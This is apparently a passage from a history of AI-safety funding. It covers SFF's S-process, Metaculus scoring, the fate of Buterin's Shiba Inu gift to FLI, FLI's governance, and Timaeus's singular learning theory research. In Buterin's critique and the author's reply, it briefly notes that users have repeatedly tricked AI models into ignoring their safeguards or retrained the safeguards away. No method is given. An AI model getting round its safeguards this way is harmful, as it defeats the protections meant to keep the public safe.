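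Tallinn also gave BERI money to pass on as grants. In 2019 about $2 million of it went to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Critch helped set up and which took over the grantmaking.

### The S-process, step by step

SFF uses a method called the S-process, short for simulation process, to turn the opinions of several advisers into a list of grants. SFF calls the advisers recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve recommenders and one funder, Tallinn. In simplified form, the method works like this:

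1. Each recommender estimates how much good a further dollar would do for each applicant. The estimate is a curve, because the first $100,000 might pay for a small group's only researcher and the fifth might add little. The recommender chooses the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the value falls in between.
2. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
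3. The funder draws a curve for each recommender, which states how much he values letting that person direct a further dollar.
4. A program spends the budget in small steps. For each step it selects the recommender with the highest value on the funder's curves, and then gives the money to the applicant with the highest value on that recommender's curves.
5. The funder reviews the result and can adjust it.

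Let *F*(*r*, *y*) be the funder's value for letting recommender *r* direct the next dollar after *r* has directed *y* dollars. Let *V*(*r*, *i*, *x*) be *r*'s value for giving the next dollar to applicant *i*, who has already received *x* dollars from everyone combined. The program finds the *r* with the largest *F*, then the *i* with the largest *V* for that *r*. It adds the amount given to that recommender's *y* and that applicant's *x*, and repeats until it has spent the budget.

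In this invented example, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, advise a funder who has $500,000. The program allocates it in steps of $100,000, though real steps would be much smaller. The table shows how much each recommender values an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 6, 2 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Forecasting site | 5, 3, 1 | 5, 3, 1 |
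| Policy group | 1, 0, 0 | 9, 5, 1 |

The funder trusts Ana somewhat more than Ben. He values letting her direct successive steps at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and letting Ben do so at 7, 5 and 3. The five highest values are Ana's 10 and 8, Ben's 7, Ana's 6 and Ben's 5, so the program consults them in that order.

Ana gives her first step to the laboratory, where she values it at 10. She gives her second to the laboratory too, because she values it at 6 there and only 5 at the forecasting site. Ben gives his first step to the policy group, where he values it at 9. On Ana's third turn, another step for the laboratory is worth only 2 to her, so she funds the forecasting site, which she still values at 5. Ben gives his last step to the policy group again, this time valuing it at 5. The laboratory and the policy group end with $200,000 each and the forecasting site with $100,000.

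If the funder had instead averaged the two sets of values and spent each step on the highest average, the laboratory would still have received $200,000, but the forecasting site would have received $200,000 and the policy group only $100,000. Averaging favours the forecasting site, which both recommenders quite like, while the S-process gives more to the policy group, which Ben thinks excellent and Ana thinks nearly worthless. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends this, and its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone supports.

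In this simplified version, the program never compares Ana's numbers with Ben's, so a recommender gains nothing by giving high scores to everything. But if Ana expects Ben to pay for a project they both like, she can gain by giving it a low value and spending her share on something else. If both do this, nobody funds the project. Discussion between the recommenders reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

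One group's enthusiasm can matter a lot, as it did for MIRI in 2025. SFF divided its recommenders that year into a main track of six people and two tracks of three, called Freedom and Fairness. The Freedom track accounted for $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 recommended for MIRI. The main track accounted for only $46,000, although two of its recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. SFF also allocated $3.6 million through an imaginary recommender whose curves were the average of all the others'. This included most of the $919,000 for FAR AI, a research group that appealed to a wider range of recommenders.

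### Peer review, programme officers and the S-process

FLI used peer review to choose its first grants. Specialists can spot technical mistakes that a general reader would miss, and academics trust a procedure they already know. But a panel that has to agree on a ranking tends to favour safe proposals over divisive ones. Expert scores can also be close to arbitrary. In 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found that reviewers of the same application did not agree about its quality.

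Open Philanthropy has relied more on programme officers, who study a field, look for promising people and recommend grants to senior staff. An officer can improve a proposal before it is funded, as Howie Lempel did in 2015 when he persuaded applicants to spread their budgets over more years. The officer can also follow the results and learn from them. But this approach depends heavily on one person's judgement and acquaintances. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy was right to disclose these ties, but doing so did not make its judgement independent.

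The S-process gives several recommenders a share of the budget and lets each back ideas the others dislike. That suits a field where experts disagree about which research is useful and a few successes may matter more than many failures. However, the recommenders have less time than a programme officer to investigate each applicant, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) brings in new ones for each round. SFF also does not generally track what grantees do after a grant, so it has no systematic way to learn which recommenders chose well. Tallinn still decides how much influence each recommender has.

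SFF publishes recommendations, and other bodies make the payments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives totals for each round up to 2024. With the 2025 announcement, they add up as follows:

| Year | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.0 |
| 2020 | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 19.4 |
| 2022 | 18.1 |
| 2023 | 42.3 |
| 2024 | 24.0 |
| 2025 | 34.9 |

The sum is about $146 million, most of it from Tallinn. Other donors have also contributed, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb in 2021. The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million that another programme, Lightspeed Grants, distributed. SFF had expected to give $10 million to $20 million in 2025, but its recommenders and Tallinn allocated much more. About $9.7 million of the 2025 total is matching pledges, which recipients can collect only if they raise money from other donors. This should make them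 less dependent on Tallinn.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86% of its money to AI and 7% to reducing biological risks, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside analysis of 89 recipients. For 2026 the fund added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

### Metaculus

The 2025 round included $750,000 for Metaculus, a forecasting website that Anthony Aguirre and the astronomer Greg Laughlin launched in 2015. Much of the argument about AI risk concerned timing, and neither side could show that its guesses were accurate. Andrew Ng, for instance, compared the risk to overpopulation on Mars but gave no date that anyone could check. Metaculus users give the probability that an event will happen by a certain time, or predict a range of dates for it, and the site scores them once the answer is known.

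The scoring has to reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. One rule that does so gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability she assigned to what happened. If she believes an event has probability *p* and reports *q*, she expects a score of *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* equals *p*. For example, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects −0.61 if she reports 70%, but −0.93 if she reports 95%, because the penalty for being confidently wrong is so large. Metaculus also combines individual forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones, and the combined forecast is usually more accurate than most contributors' own forecasts.

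This works best for questions that people can settle within a few years, such as whether an AI system will pass a particular test. A forecaster who does well on those may still be poor at predicting events decades away. Questions about extinction are worse, because nobody would be alive to be scored if it happened, so a forecaster who wants a good score has a reason to report a low probability whatever she believes.

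## Vitalik Buterin's 2021 cryptocurrency gift and where the money went

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent less than $500,000 in 2020 and ended the year with net assets of $2.4 million. A year later it had $537 million, nearly ten times the grant that started Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Almost all of the new money came from the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who gave FLI cryptocurrency that he had never asked for and expected to collapse.

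### Tokens he had not asked for

Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a public ledger on which anyone can create a new token and send it to any address without the recipient's consent. In August 2020 someone using the name Ryoshi created Shiba Inu, a token named after a breed of dog in imitation of the joke currency Dogecoin, and gave Buterin half of the supply of one quadrillion. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*, quote Ryoshi as saying that Shiba Inu would "grow and survive" as long as Buterin did not sell. The gift also let promoters advertise that Buterin owned half the supply. He later called this a marketing gimmick, according to U.Today's *Vitalik Buterin Unveils What He Did With 500 Trillion SHIB*, and the makers of other dog-themed tokens tried it too.

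In early 2021 the price rose so fast that these holdings were worth more than $1 billion on paper. Buterin thought the bubble would soon burst, so he sold what he could for ether, Ethereum's main currency, and gave the proceeds to various causes. On 12 May he sent more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu tokens to a fund for COVID-19 relief in India. A few days later he destroyed about 410 trillion, or 90% of what he had left, by sending them to an address that nobody can use. He announced that the remaining 10% would go to a charity that also tried to prevent large-scale loss of life, but with a longer-term focus.

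Buterin chose FLI, whose Asilomar conference he had attended in 2017. Its staff had shown him a plan covering biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work to promote peace and help people find out what is true. If the published figures are right, FLI received about 45 trillion tokens.

### Why he expected so little

Buterin expected FLI to get at most $10 million to $25 million for the tokens. The paper value of a holding is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, but that price applies only to the next small sale. New tokens often trade through an automated pool that holds both the token and ether. In the most common design, the pool sets its price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. If the pool holds *T* tokens and ether worth *R* dollars, someone who sells *s* tokens at once receives *R* × *s* / (*T* + *s*), ignoring fees, which is never more than *R*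 however many tokens they sell.

In a hypothetical example, a pool holds 10 trillion tokens and $100 million of ether, so each token costs a thousandth of a cent. At that price, 40 trillion tokens are worth $400 million on paper. Selling them all to the pool at once would bring in $80 million and lower the price by 96%.

The price of Shiba Inu fell 33% on the news of Buterin's gift to the Indian relief fund, before the fund could have sold much. Kris Marszalek, who ran the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the market could not absorb 50 trillion tokens and that the fund should sell slowly.

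A seller who spreads sales over several weeks can take out much more money than the market holds on any one day, because new buyers put money back between sales. Large exchanges also listed Shiba Inu during 2021, which brought in many more buyers. FLI ended up with more than twenty times Buterin's highest estimate.

### One gift, several figures

The usual figure for the gift, $665.8 million, is the market value of the tokens when FLI received them. Accounting rules require a charity to record a donated asset at that value, even if it later sells for a different amount. ProPublica's copy of FLI's 2021 tax return shows total contributions of $670.5 million. The remaining $4.7 million presumably came from other donors.

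The same return shows a loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets. If all of that loss was on the tokens, FLI sold them for about $542 million, or 81% of their recorded value. Buterin's figure of about $500 million is therefore a fair approximation of what FLI received. U.Today mistakenly reports that Buterin himself converted the tokens into half a billion dollars.

The table shows where the money went next, in millions of dollars. The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from the tax returns, those for 2022 from the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*, those for 2023 and 2024 from its *Audited Financial Statements*, and those for 2025 from its latest audit.

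| Year | Contributions | Spending, including grants | Investment gains or losses | Net assets at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 670.5 | 16.1 | −123.6 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 379.0 | −150.8 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 16.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 0 | 4.3 |

The table leaves out interest, dividends and a few small adjustments, so the rows do not add up exactly.

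In 2022 FLI lost 28% of the money it had at the start of the year. Shares, bonds and cryptocurrencies all fell that year, but the main index of large American companies fell by only about 19%, so FLI had probably put some of the money into riskier assets. Its 2022 tax return shows a smaller loss of $90.0 million because the revenue figure includes only gains and losses on assets that FLI sold. The other $60.8 million was a fall in the value of assets it had not sold. FLI held only $11.4 million of investments at the end of the year, so it had probably given most of the unsold assets to other charities.

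### Who received the $372.7 million

Grants made up 98% of FLI's spending in 2022. Kindora, a company that makes fundraising software, publishes a list of the larger grants from FLI's tax returns. The largest by far is $162,587,667 "to establish the Lightcone Foundation, a related organization to FLI". The foundation is not the similarly named organisation that runs the LessWrong forum.

FLI gave Lightcone $162.6 million in 2022. Lightcone's own tax return places the grant in that year. Kindora dates it to 2025, which cannot be right, because FLI's grants that year totalled only $26.7 million. Siviq, another database of returns, lists Lightcone's 2022 revenue as $163,342,236, and Grantable's *Lightcone Foundation* lists its investment income as about $755,000. Subtracting the investment income leaves almost exactly the amount of FLI's grant, so Lightcone had little other income that year.

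The second recipient is the Future of Life Foundation, which helps start new organisations. Kindora lists a grant of $25,025,000 to establish and fund it, and Cause IQ shows the foundation received the same amount in 2022. Its president was Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director.

Together these two bodies received $187.6 million, just over half of the year's grants. Kindora's list does not account for the other $185 million. Some of it may have gone to foreign recipients, which a charity does not have to name on its return, or the list may be incomplete. This is the largest gap in the public record of Buterin's gift, and FLI could fill it with a brief statement on its website.

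At least some of the money passed through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which sponsored the donor-advised fund that had paid FLI's first grants in 2015. FLI gave the foundation $10 million for charitable work supporting FLI's mission. Kindora dates this payment to 2024, but FLI's grants for that whole year came to $7.3 million. The payment more likely belongs to 2021, when FLI's spending jumped to $16.1 million although it still had hardly any staff. Lightcone's only grant in its first year was also $10 million, and Impala's *Lightcone Foundation* indicates that it went to the same community foundation. Both payments probably went into donor-advised funds, in which case neither FLI's nor Lightcone's return lists the final recipients.

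Lightcone ended 2022 with $147.7 million, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has since been funded largely by its own group. In 2024 FLI received $21.1 million in contributions, including $21.05 million in donated investments. According to an earlier version of its finances page, individual and new donors provided $85,000 that year and the endowment covered the rest. FLI's accounts therefore record as a donation money that its website describes as its own savings. In 2025 Lightcone supplied $45.2 million. If it also supplied the donated investments of 2024, it paid FLI $66 million in two years, or 45% of what it held at the end of 2022, though investment gains will have replaced some of that.

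### Independence and accountability

Besides Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation, the related organisations in FLI's 2025 accounts are Future of Life Europe, Future of Life Asia, Future of Life Action and Research, the Windfall Trust, and Wise Ancestors, which works on species conservation. They share costs and staff. At the end of 2025, the Future of Life Foundation owed FLI $959,308, mostly for pay and other bills that FLI had covered, and FLI owed the foundation $430,343 for consultants.

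Lightcone also has close ties to FLI's other founders. A directory entry, *Lightcone Foundation*, lists Max Tegmark as the foundation's contact. According to the foundation's first tax return, its president and treasurer belong to the same family. They are presumably Tegmark and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, both directors of FLI.

One good reason to keep a reserve in a separate charity is that it would be harder to reach if someone sued FLI over one of its campaigns. The founders can also start new organisations without the years of grant applications that CSER went through. FLI's auditors recorded no fundraising costs in 2025. FLI can also turn down money from whole classes of donor and take positions that its largest donor dislikes.

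The drawback of this freedom is that the group doesn't have to persuade anyone outside it. Open Philanthropy, which helped to pay for FLI's first grants, later judged the results project by project. A funder that did this today could threaten to leave if it disliked the results. Lightcone is unlikely to do so, because the people who would judge the results also run FLI.

US law usually creates some outside pressure of this kind. To avoid the stricter rules for private foundations, a charity normally has to show that a good part of its income, often a third, comes from the general public, government or other public charities. FLI's accounts classify it under section 509(a)(3) of the tax code, which covers organisations that support other charities. These organisations do not have to pass this test, so FLI can get 99% of its income from one donor without becoming a private foundation.

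The lack of outsiders on FLI's board is easiest to see in its pay. In 2022 FLI paid Tegmark $466,421, Aguirre $391,144 and Chita-Tegmark $91,827. The year before, it had paid Aguirre $62,118 and the other two nothing. In 2025 it paid one director a salary of $470,826 and another $333,185 in consulting fees. The salary was almost certainly Aguirre's, since he earned nearly the same in 2024. These sums are not extraordinary for an American charity that spends $46 million a year, and they are small compared with what it gives away. But a board usually shows that pay is reasonable by leaving the decision to directors who have nothing to gain from it, and at FLI only Jaan Tallinn and Viktoriya Krakovna clearly qualify.

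Some of the grants raise the same concern. Kindora lists three, worth $8.3 million in total, to the Improve the News Foundation, a charity that Tegmark founded to help readers compare how different outlets cover the same story. These grants fit the plan that FLI had shown Buterin, which included helping people find out what is true, but they are also payments from one organisation led by Tegmark to another. FLI disclosed in its return for 2022, as the law requires, that it had transactions involving a conflict of interest, but ProPublica's summary does not identify them.

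FLI is therefore better described as independent of its donors than as independent in general, because it depends heavily on five people. Four of them have known one another since before 2015 through physics conferences, Tallinn's donations or marriage.

### Fellowships, and an offer to a Swedish newspaper

In July 2021 FLI announced a $25 million grant programme, the first public use of Buterin's money. This was less than 5% of what the tokens had sold for, but more than three times the size of the 2015 programme. The new programme included fellowships in Buterin's name for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who studied how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and how to prevent one. Doctoral fellows received tuition, a stipend of up to $40,000 a year and money for research expenses for up to five years.

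The fellowships therefore avoided the small sums and yearly renewals that had troubled the 2015 grantees. A fellowship is also tied to the student, so it helps people early in their careers who would never have led their own team. FLI later added fellowships on AI governance in the United States and China.

Other grants covered much of the plan that had attracted Buterin. Kindora's list includes $619,861 for university research on the consequences of nuclear war, $1.1 million to launch Wise Ancestors, and $750,000 for the Federation of American Scientists to study how AI affects global risks. Atomic scientists founded the federation in 1945. FLI also gave $1.5 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, $365,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for its work with Stuart Russell's centre, and $247,000 to the Foresight Institute for a course on imagining future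 worlds.

FLI's reputation was seriously harmed by an offer of $100,000 to a foundation connected with *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right Swedish newspaper, which the Swedish anti-racist magazine *Expo* reported in January 2023. Tegmark had signed a letter of intent in 2022, and his brother had contributed to the newspaper. FLI replied that it had withdrawn the offer in November 2022, before any journalist asked about it, when further checks showed what kind of newspaper it was. It had paid nothing, and it condemned Nazism and denied that it would ever knowingly support such a group.

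FLI's explanation is believable, because it never paid the money and has funded nothing else like this. But a charity with half a billion dollars still promised a grant before looking into the recipient. Anyone who reads Swedish could have discovered the paper's politics in a few minutes, and Tegmark grew up in Stockholm. FLI had used outside reviewers for its 2015 grants, but in this case a personal acquaintance seems to have been enough to get a proposal a long way. FLI gave out $372.7 million that same year on a payroll of about $2 million, so it had few staff to check applicants.

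### Money from AI companies

The Future of Life Institute says on its finances page that it does not accept donations from governments, large technology companies or any company trying to build artificial general intelligence. It lists Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as examples of companies it would refuse, although Musk paid for FLI's first grants. FLI can easily afford this policy while its reserve lasts, but the policy is still worth having because an organisation that asks lawmakers to restrict AI companies would lose a good deal of credibility if those companies paid its staff.

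However, the rule applies only to companies, not to their shareholders. Tallinn was on FLI's board when he led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and he has remained on it since. According to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, that round valued Anthropic at about $461 million, and the share price set for its stock-market listing in late 2026 valued it at about $1.5 trillion. That is more than 3,000 times the 2021 valuation, though later share issues will have reduced his portion of the company. The size of his stake is not public, but his gain could run to tens of billions of dollars.

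FLI has changed its description of Tallinn's role. In June 2026 its website stated that donors did not influence its positions, "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". According to the current version, he is one of five directors, all bound by the same conflict-of-interest policy, and no other donor has any influence. The two versions are compatible, but the older one made it plainer that a man who has given FLI money also helps decide what it argues for.

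A typical policy of this kind requires a director to disclose a financial interest and stay out of decisions that affect it. This works well when a charity is renting an office from a director's cousin, but badly here, because nearly every position FLI takes on AI affects the value of Anthropic. Tallinn could hardly serve as a director if he abstained from all such decisions, but if he takes part in them, the policy protects FLI only against narrower conflicts.

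It is unclear how Tallinn's shares in Anthropic would influence him. The limits on AI development that FLI demands would probably cost Anthropic's shareholders a lot, so a director who wanted to protect his investment would oppose them, but Tallinn has publicly supported them. A subtler danger is that FLI might treat Anthropic more gently than its competitors. FLI publishes an index that grades AI companies on safety, and Anthropic got the highest grade in 2025, a C+. Outside experts award the grades, and many people with no stake in Anthropic would also rank it first, but FLI could defend the result more easily if none of its directors owned shares in the company.

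Tallinn's friends and colleagues have defended the investment. According to ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, the Estonian public broadcaster's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, they say he reasoned that someone who did not care about safety would otherwise have taken his place, and that he can give the profits to AI-safety charities. By his own published list, he has given about $170 million to such work, and the newspaper estimates his fortune at $12 billion.

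The first part of this defence is weaker than it looks. If other investors were ready to replace him, his money made little difference to whether Anthropic got started, which reduces his responsibility for the company. But it also means the investment did good only if he used his position to make Anthropic more careful, and little public evidence shows whether he did. The second part is stronger, since the profits could pay for many more years of research, though relying on them would leave much of the field dependent on the share price of a company it is supposed to watch.

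### Buterin's objection

On 13 March 2026 Buterin published a long post on X to "clear the record" about FLI. People had been linking him to its political campaigns because of his gift. He wrote that he had no part in them and did not agree with the approach. FLI likewise describes him as its largest donor by far, with no formal or informal role in its decisions.

Buterin complained that he had supported a broad plan for reducing existential risks, but FLI had since turned to cultural and political action. He also thought this kind of action was dangerous in itself. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* quotes his worry that well-funded political campaigns can solve problems in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile", even when nobody intends it.

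Buterin's example was FLI's main approach to preventing engineered pandemics, which, as he described it, is to build safeguards into AI models and DNA-synthesis machines so that they won't make anything dangerous. He thought this fragile, because people can trick a model into ignoring its safeguards or retrain it to remove them. He argued that anyone who relies entirely on such safeguards will then want to ban open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and alter. Because other countries and companies may keep building these models, the next step would be to help one trusted company dominate the world and stop the rest from catching up. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes his conclusion that such approaches "make the rest of the world your enemy".

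The first step of this argument is sound, as users have repeatedly got around the safeguards on AI models. But a safeguard that sometimes fails can still be useful, like a lock that stops most burglars. Buterin's objection is really to relying on safeguards alone, which few people in biosecurity recommend. The last step does not describe FLI very well, because FLI campaigns for limits on every company and has not asked governments to put one of them in charge. His warning is more persuasive about how governments might use powers that FLI helps them to obtain, because a campaigner has little control over how officials use a law after it passes.

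Buterin prefers to fund technology that helps people defend themselves, and he had recently committed about $40 million to secure hardware and software. An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to be forced to use the technology. But it may be too slow, a particular threat may have no defence, and it would not stop a company from building a superintelligence.

According to Buterin, FLI replied that the situation had changed since 2021. It said artificial general intelligence was now much closer and AI companies were spending heavily on lobbying, so a group that only did research would lose. In saying this, FLI conceded that it had changed direction and gave a reasonable case for doing so.

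FLI's accounts support Buterin on that point. It spent $1.0 million on marketing and communications in 2023, $1.9 million in 2024 and $5.8 million in 2025. Their share of its non-grant spending rose from 13% in 2023 to 30% in 2025. FLI did not abandon the rest of the plan, as its grants for work on nuclear war and biodiversity show, but those grants are small by comparison.

Buterin has no legal complaint, since he attached no conditions to the gift. He might have attached some if he had known he was giving away half a billion dollars, because a donor who expects to give $25 million at most, in tokens that may be worthless within weeks, has less reason to negotiate. He also cannot influence FLI by withholding future gifts while it has Lightcone's money to spend. In the same post he praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI had recently supported, for trying to unite people around keeping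 humans in charge.

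## Research groups founded by physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists, 2021 to 2026

Until about 2020, outsiders who wanted technical AI-safety research mostly paid computer scientists to do it. MIRI and FHI had researchers of their own, but MIRI's mathematics had little to do with the neural networks AI companies were building. Since then, people trained in physics, mathematics and neuroscience have started groups that experiment on language models, using theories from their old fields. Other researchers can repeat these experiments and find mistakes in them, which was rarely possible with the early arguments about superintelligence.

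### Routes into machine learning

Max Tegmark worked on cosmology and quantum information for about 25 years before he turned to machine learning in the 2010s. At first his group at MIT often used neural networks to do physics, for example to find the equation behind a set of measurements. Later it studied the networks themselves. Tegmark and his student Wes Gurnee found that a language model's internal activity contains the approximate latitude and longitude of places mentioned in its training text, and that a simple linear formula can extract them. Tegmark and other colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle.

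This kind of work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find out what computations a trained network performs. It matters for safety because developers can see what a model does in a test but usually cannot tell why, or whether it would do the same outside the test.

Tegmark had a permanent post and could change subject without losing his salary. For people who cannot, the main route into AI safety is a fellowship called PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems). It began in 2022, and the organisation that runs it is now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt). Nora Ammann, one of its founders, has a background in the philosophy of science. The fellowship pairs researchers in fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics and political theory with an AI safety mentor for three months. In the summer of 2026, PrincInt offered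 fellows in London $4,000 a month and help with housing. Its first winter fellowship starts in Cape Town in November.

Open Philanthropy gave PIBBSS $239,000 in 2023. Three more grants, totalling $1,686,290, followed in April 2025, according to *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025), published by Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors. PIBBSS says former fellows have gone on to work at Anthropic, Google, Oxford and the British government's AI Security Institute, among other places. The programme evidently attracts able people, but some of them might have moved into AI safety without it. PIBBSS's review of the 2024 fellowship quotes a mentor who called one fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper" in interpretability. That is good for a newcomer, but it does not suggest that the fellow's old field supplied an insight the specialists lacked.

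Other physicists went straight to AI companies. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who all have doctorates in physics, worked on a 2020 study at OpenAI that looked for simple scaling laws in the performance of language models. They found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as the model grows. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten cut the loss by about 16%, given enough data and computing power. In 2021 the three helped to found Anthropic, which employs many more safety researchers than any of the groups in this section but is a company that sells the systems it studies. The scaling laws gave every AI company a reason to build larger models, so work by physicists has probably done more so far to speed AI up than to make it safe.

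### Timaeus and singular learning theory

*Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced a non-profit in October 2023 that would look for breakthroughs in alignment using "deep ideas from mathematics and the sciences". Its executive director, Jesse Hoogland, has a background in physics (MATS, *Jesse Hoogland*). Timaeus planned to use singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe had developed from algebraic geometry. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician from the University of Melbourne who is now Timaeus's director of research, did the most to bring the theory to the attention of AI safety researchers.

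Open Philanthropy gave Timaeus $1,557,000 in January 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025). By April 2026 Timaeus had about 20 people in Berkeley, Melbourne, London and elsewhere, and was advertising research jobs at $80,000 to $200,000 a year. That funding would not pay a team of that size for even one year, so other funders must contribute a good deal. Timaeus names the AI Security Institute as one of them but does not disclose amounts.

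Singular learning theory tries to explain why large neural networks generalise, meaning that they do well on examples they have not seen. Under older theories, a network with enough parameters to memorise random noise should memorise its training data and learn nothing useful. The VC dimension, a standard measure of a model's complexity, depends on the most complicated patterns the model could fit. For a large network it is so big that the guarantee it gives about performance on unseen examples is worthless. Hoogland's essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* argues that such networks are simpler than they look, because many different parameter settings do the same thing. For example, doubling the signal into a common type of artificial neuron and halving the signal out of it does not change the network's output. Murfet told Filan (2024), in *Singular Learning Theory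 with Daniel Murfet*, that some of these ways of changing the parameters without changing the output are boring, while the interesting ones depend on what the network has learned.

Watanabe's main formula compares regions of parameter settings after a model has seen some data:

*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*

*F* is the free energy of a region, the negative logarithm of the total weight that the data give to the parameter settings in it, so a region with a lower *F* is more probable. The number of training examples is *n*, and *L* is the average loss per example at the best setting in the region. The local learning coefficient, *λ*, measures how precisely the parameters have to be set. *F* is therefore higher for regions that fit the data badly or need more precise settings.

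*λ* describes how quickly the volume of settings whose loss is within a small amount *ε* of the minimum shrinks as *ε* does. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that, apart from a logarithmic factor, this volume is proportional to *ε* raised to the power *λ*.

Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and its loss rises from its minimum as *w*². The loss is within *ε* of its minimum when *w* lies between −*ε*^(1/2) and *ε*^(1/2), a range of width 2*ε*^(1/2), so *λ* is 1/2. If the loss instead rises as *w*⁴, the range has width 2*ε*^(1/4), and *λ* is 1/4. When *ε* is 0.0001, the first range is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2.

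A dataset of *n* examples can rule out settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/*n*. The remaining volume is roughly (1/*n*)^*λ*, and its negative logarithm is *λ* log *n*, the second term of the formula. For a million examples, the *w*⁴ minimum has about 32 times as much volume left as the *w*² minimum. If both fit the data equally well, the flatter one is favoured, and more strongly as *n* grows.

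In ordinary statistical models, the loss rises with the square of the distance from its minimum in each of *d* directions, so *λ* is *d*/2. This gives the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, an older rule for choosing between models. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that Watanabe's formula extends the rule to flatter minima. A direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to *λ*, so a network with a billion parameters can have the complexity of a much smaller one.

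A fit and a flatness penalty can also pull in opposite directions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a tiny network that has to squeeze six features into two dimensions. It can arrange five of them as a pentagon, with *L* = 0.06874 and *λ* = 7, or all six as a hexagon, with *L* = 0.04819 and *λ* = 8.5. The hexagon fits better but pins down three more parameters, each of which adds 1/2 to *λ*. Putting these values into the formula gives:

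| Training examples | *F* for the pentagon | *F* for the hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.1 | 44.0 |
| 10,000 | 751.9 | 560.2 |

The simpler pentagon is more probable with 100 examples, and the hexagon is more probable with 10,000. The formula therefore predicts that a model can switch abruptly from one solution to another as the amount of data grows. Safety researchers would like to know about such switches in advance, because a model might acquire a dangerous ability during one.

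Watanabe proved his results for Bayesian learning, which weighs every possible setting of a network's parameters. But developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through those settings towards lower error and may never reach the most probable region. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) acknowledges that the evidence is much stronger in the Bayesian case and that nobody knows whether the link with generalisation holds outside it. Estimates of *λ* do change at recognisable stages of learning in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so the theory describes something real about training, but these changes do not yet explain why the networks learn.

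Machine-learning researchers suggested in the 1990s that flat minima generalise better. Their measures of flatness were flawed, because rescaling a network's weights could make a flat minimum look sharp without changing anything the network computed. Singular learning theory improved on their explanation with the learning coefficient, which does not have this flaw and counts free directions exactly.

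Timaeus has two main research programmes, spectroscopy and patterning. In spectroscopy, researchers work out how a model's components would respond to a small change in the training data, and group pieces of text that cause similar responses. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports that groups found in a model with 14 million parameters still made sense in models with up to 1.4 billion. *Patterning* (2026), by George Wang and Murfet, reverses the method by changing the weight of training examples to encourage or prevent a particular structure in the model. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) tries this on a reward model, a kind of model that companies use to score a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models commonly learn to prefer long answers, though developers have simpler ways to penalise length.

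Three computer scientists in Los Angeles have independently tested the theory on a model with about a billion parameters (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*). They switched off parts of the model to identify which of its 144 components help it close brackets in the right order, then measured the geometry around every component at 154 points in training. At the end of training, switching off components with a higher estimated *λ* tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. For brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

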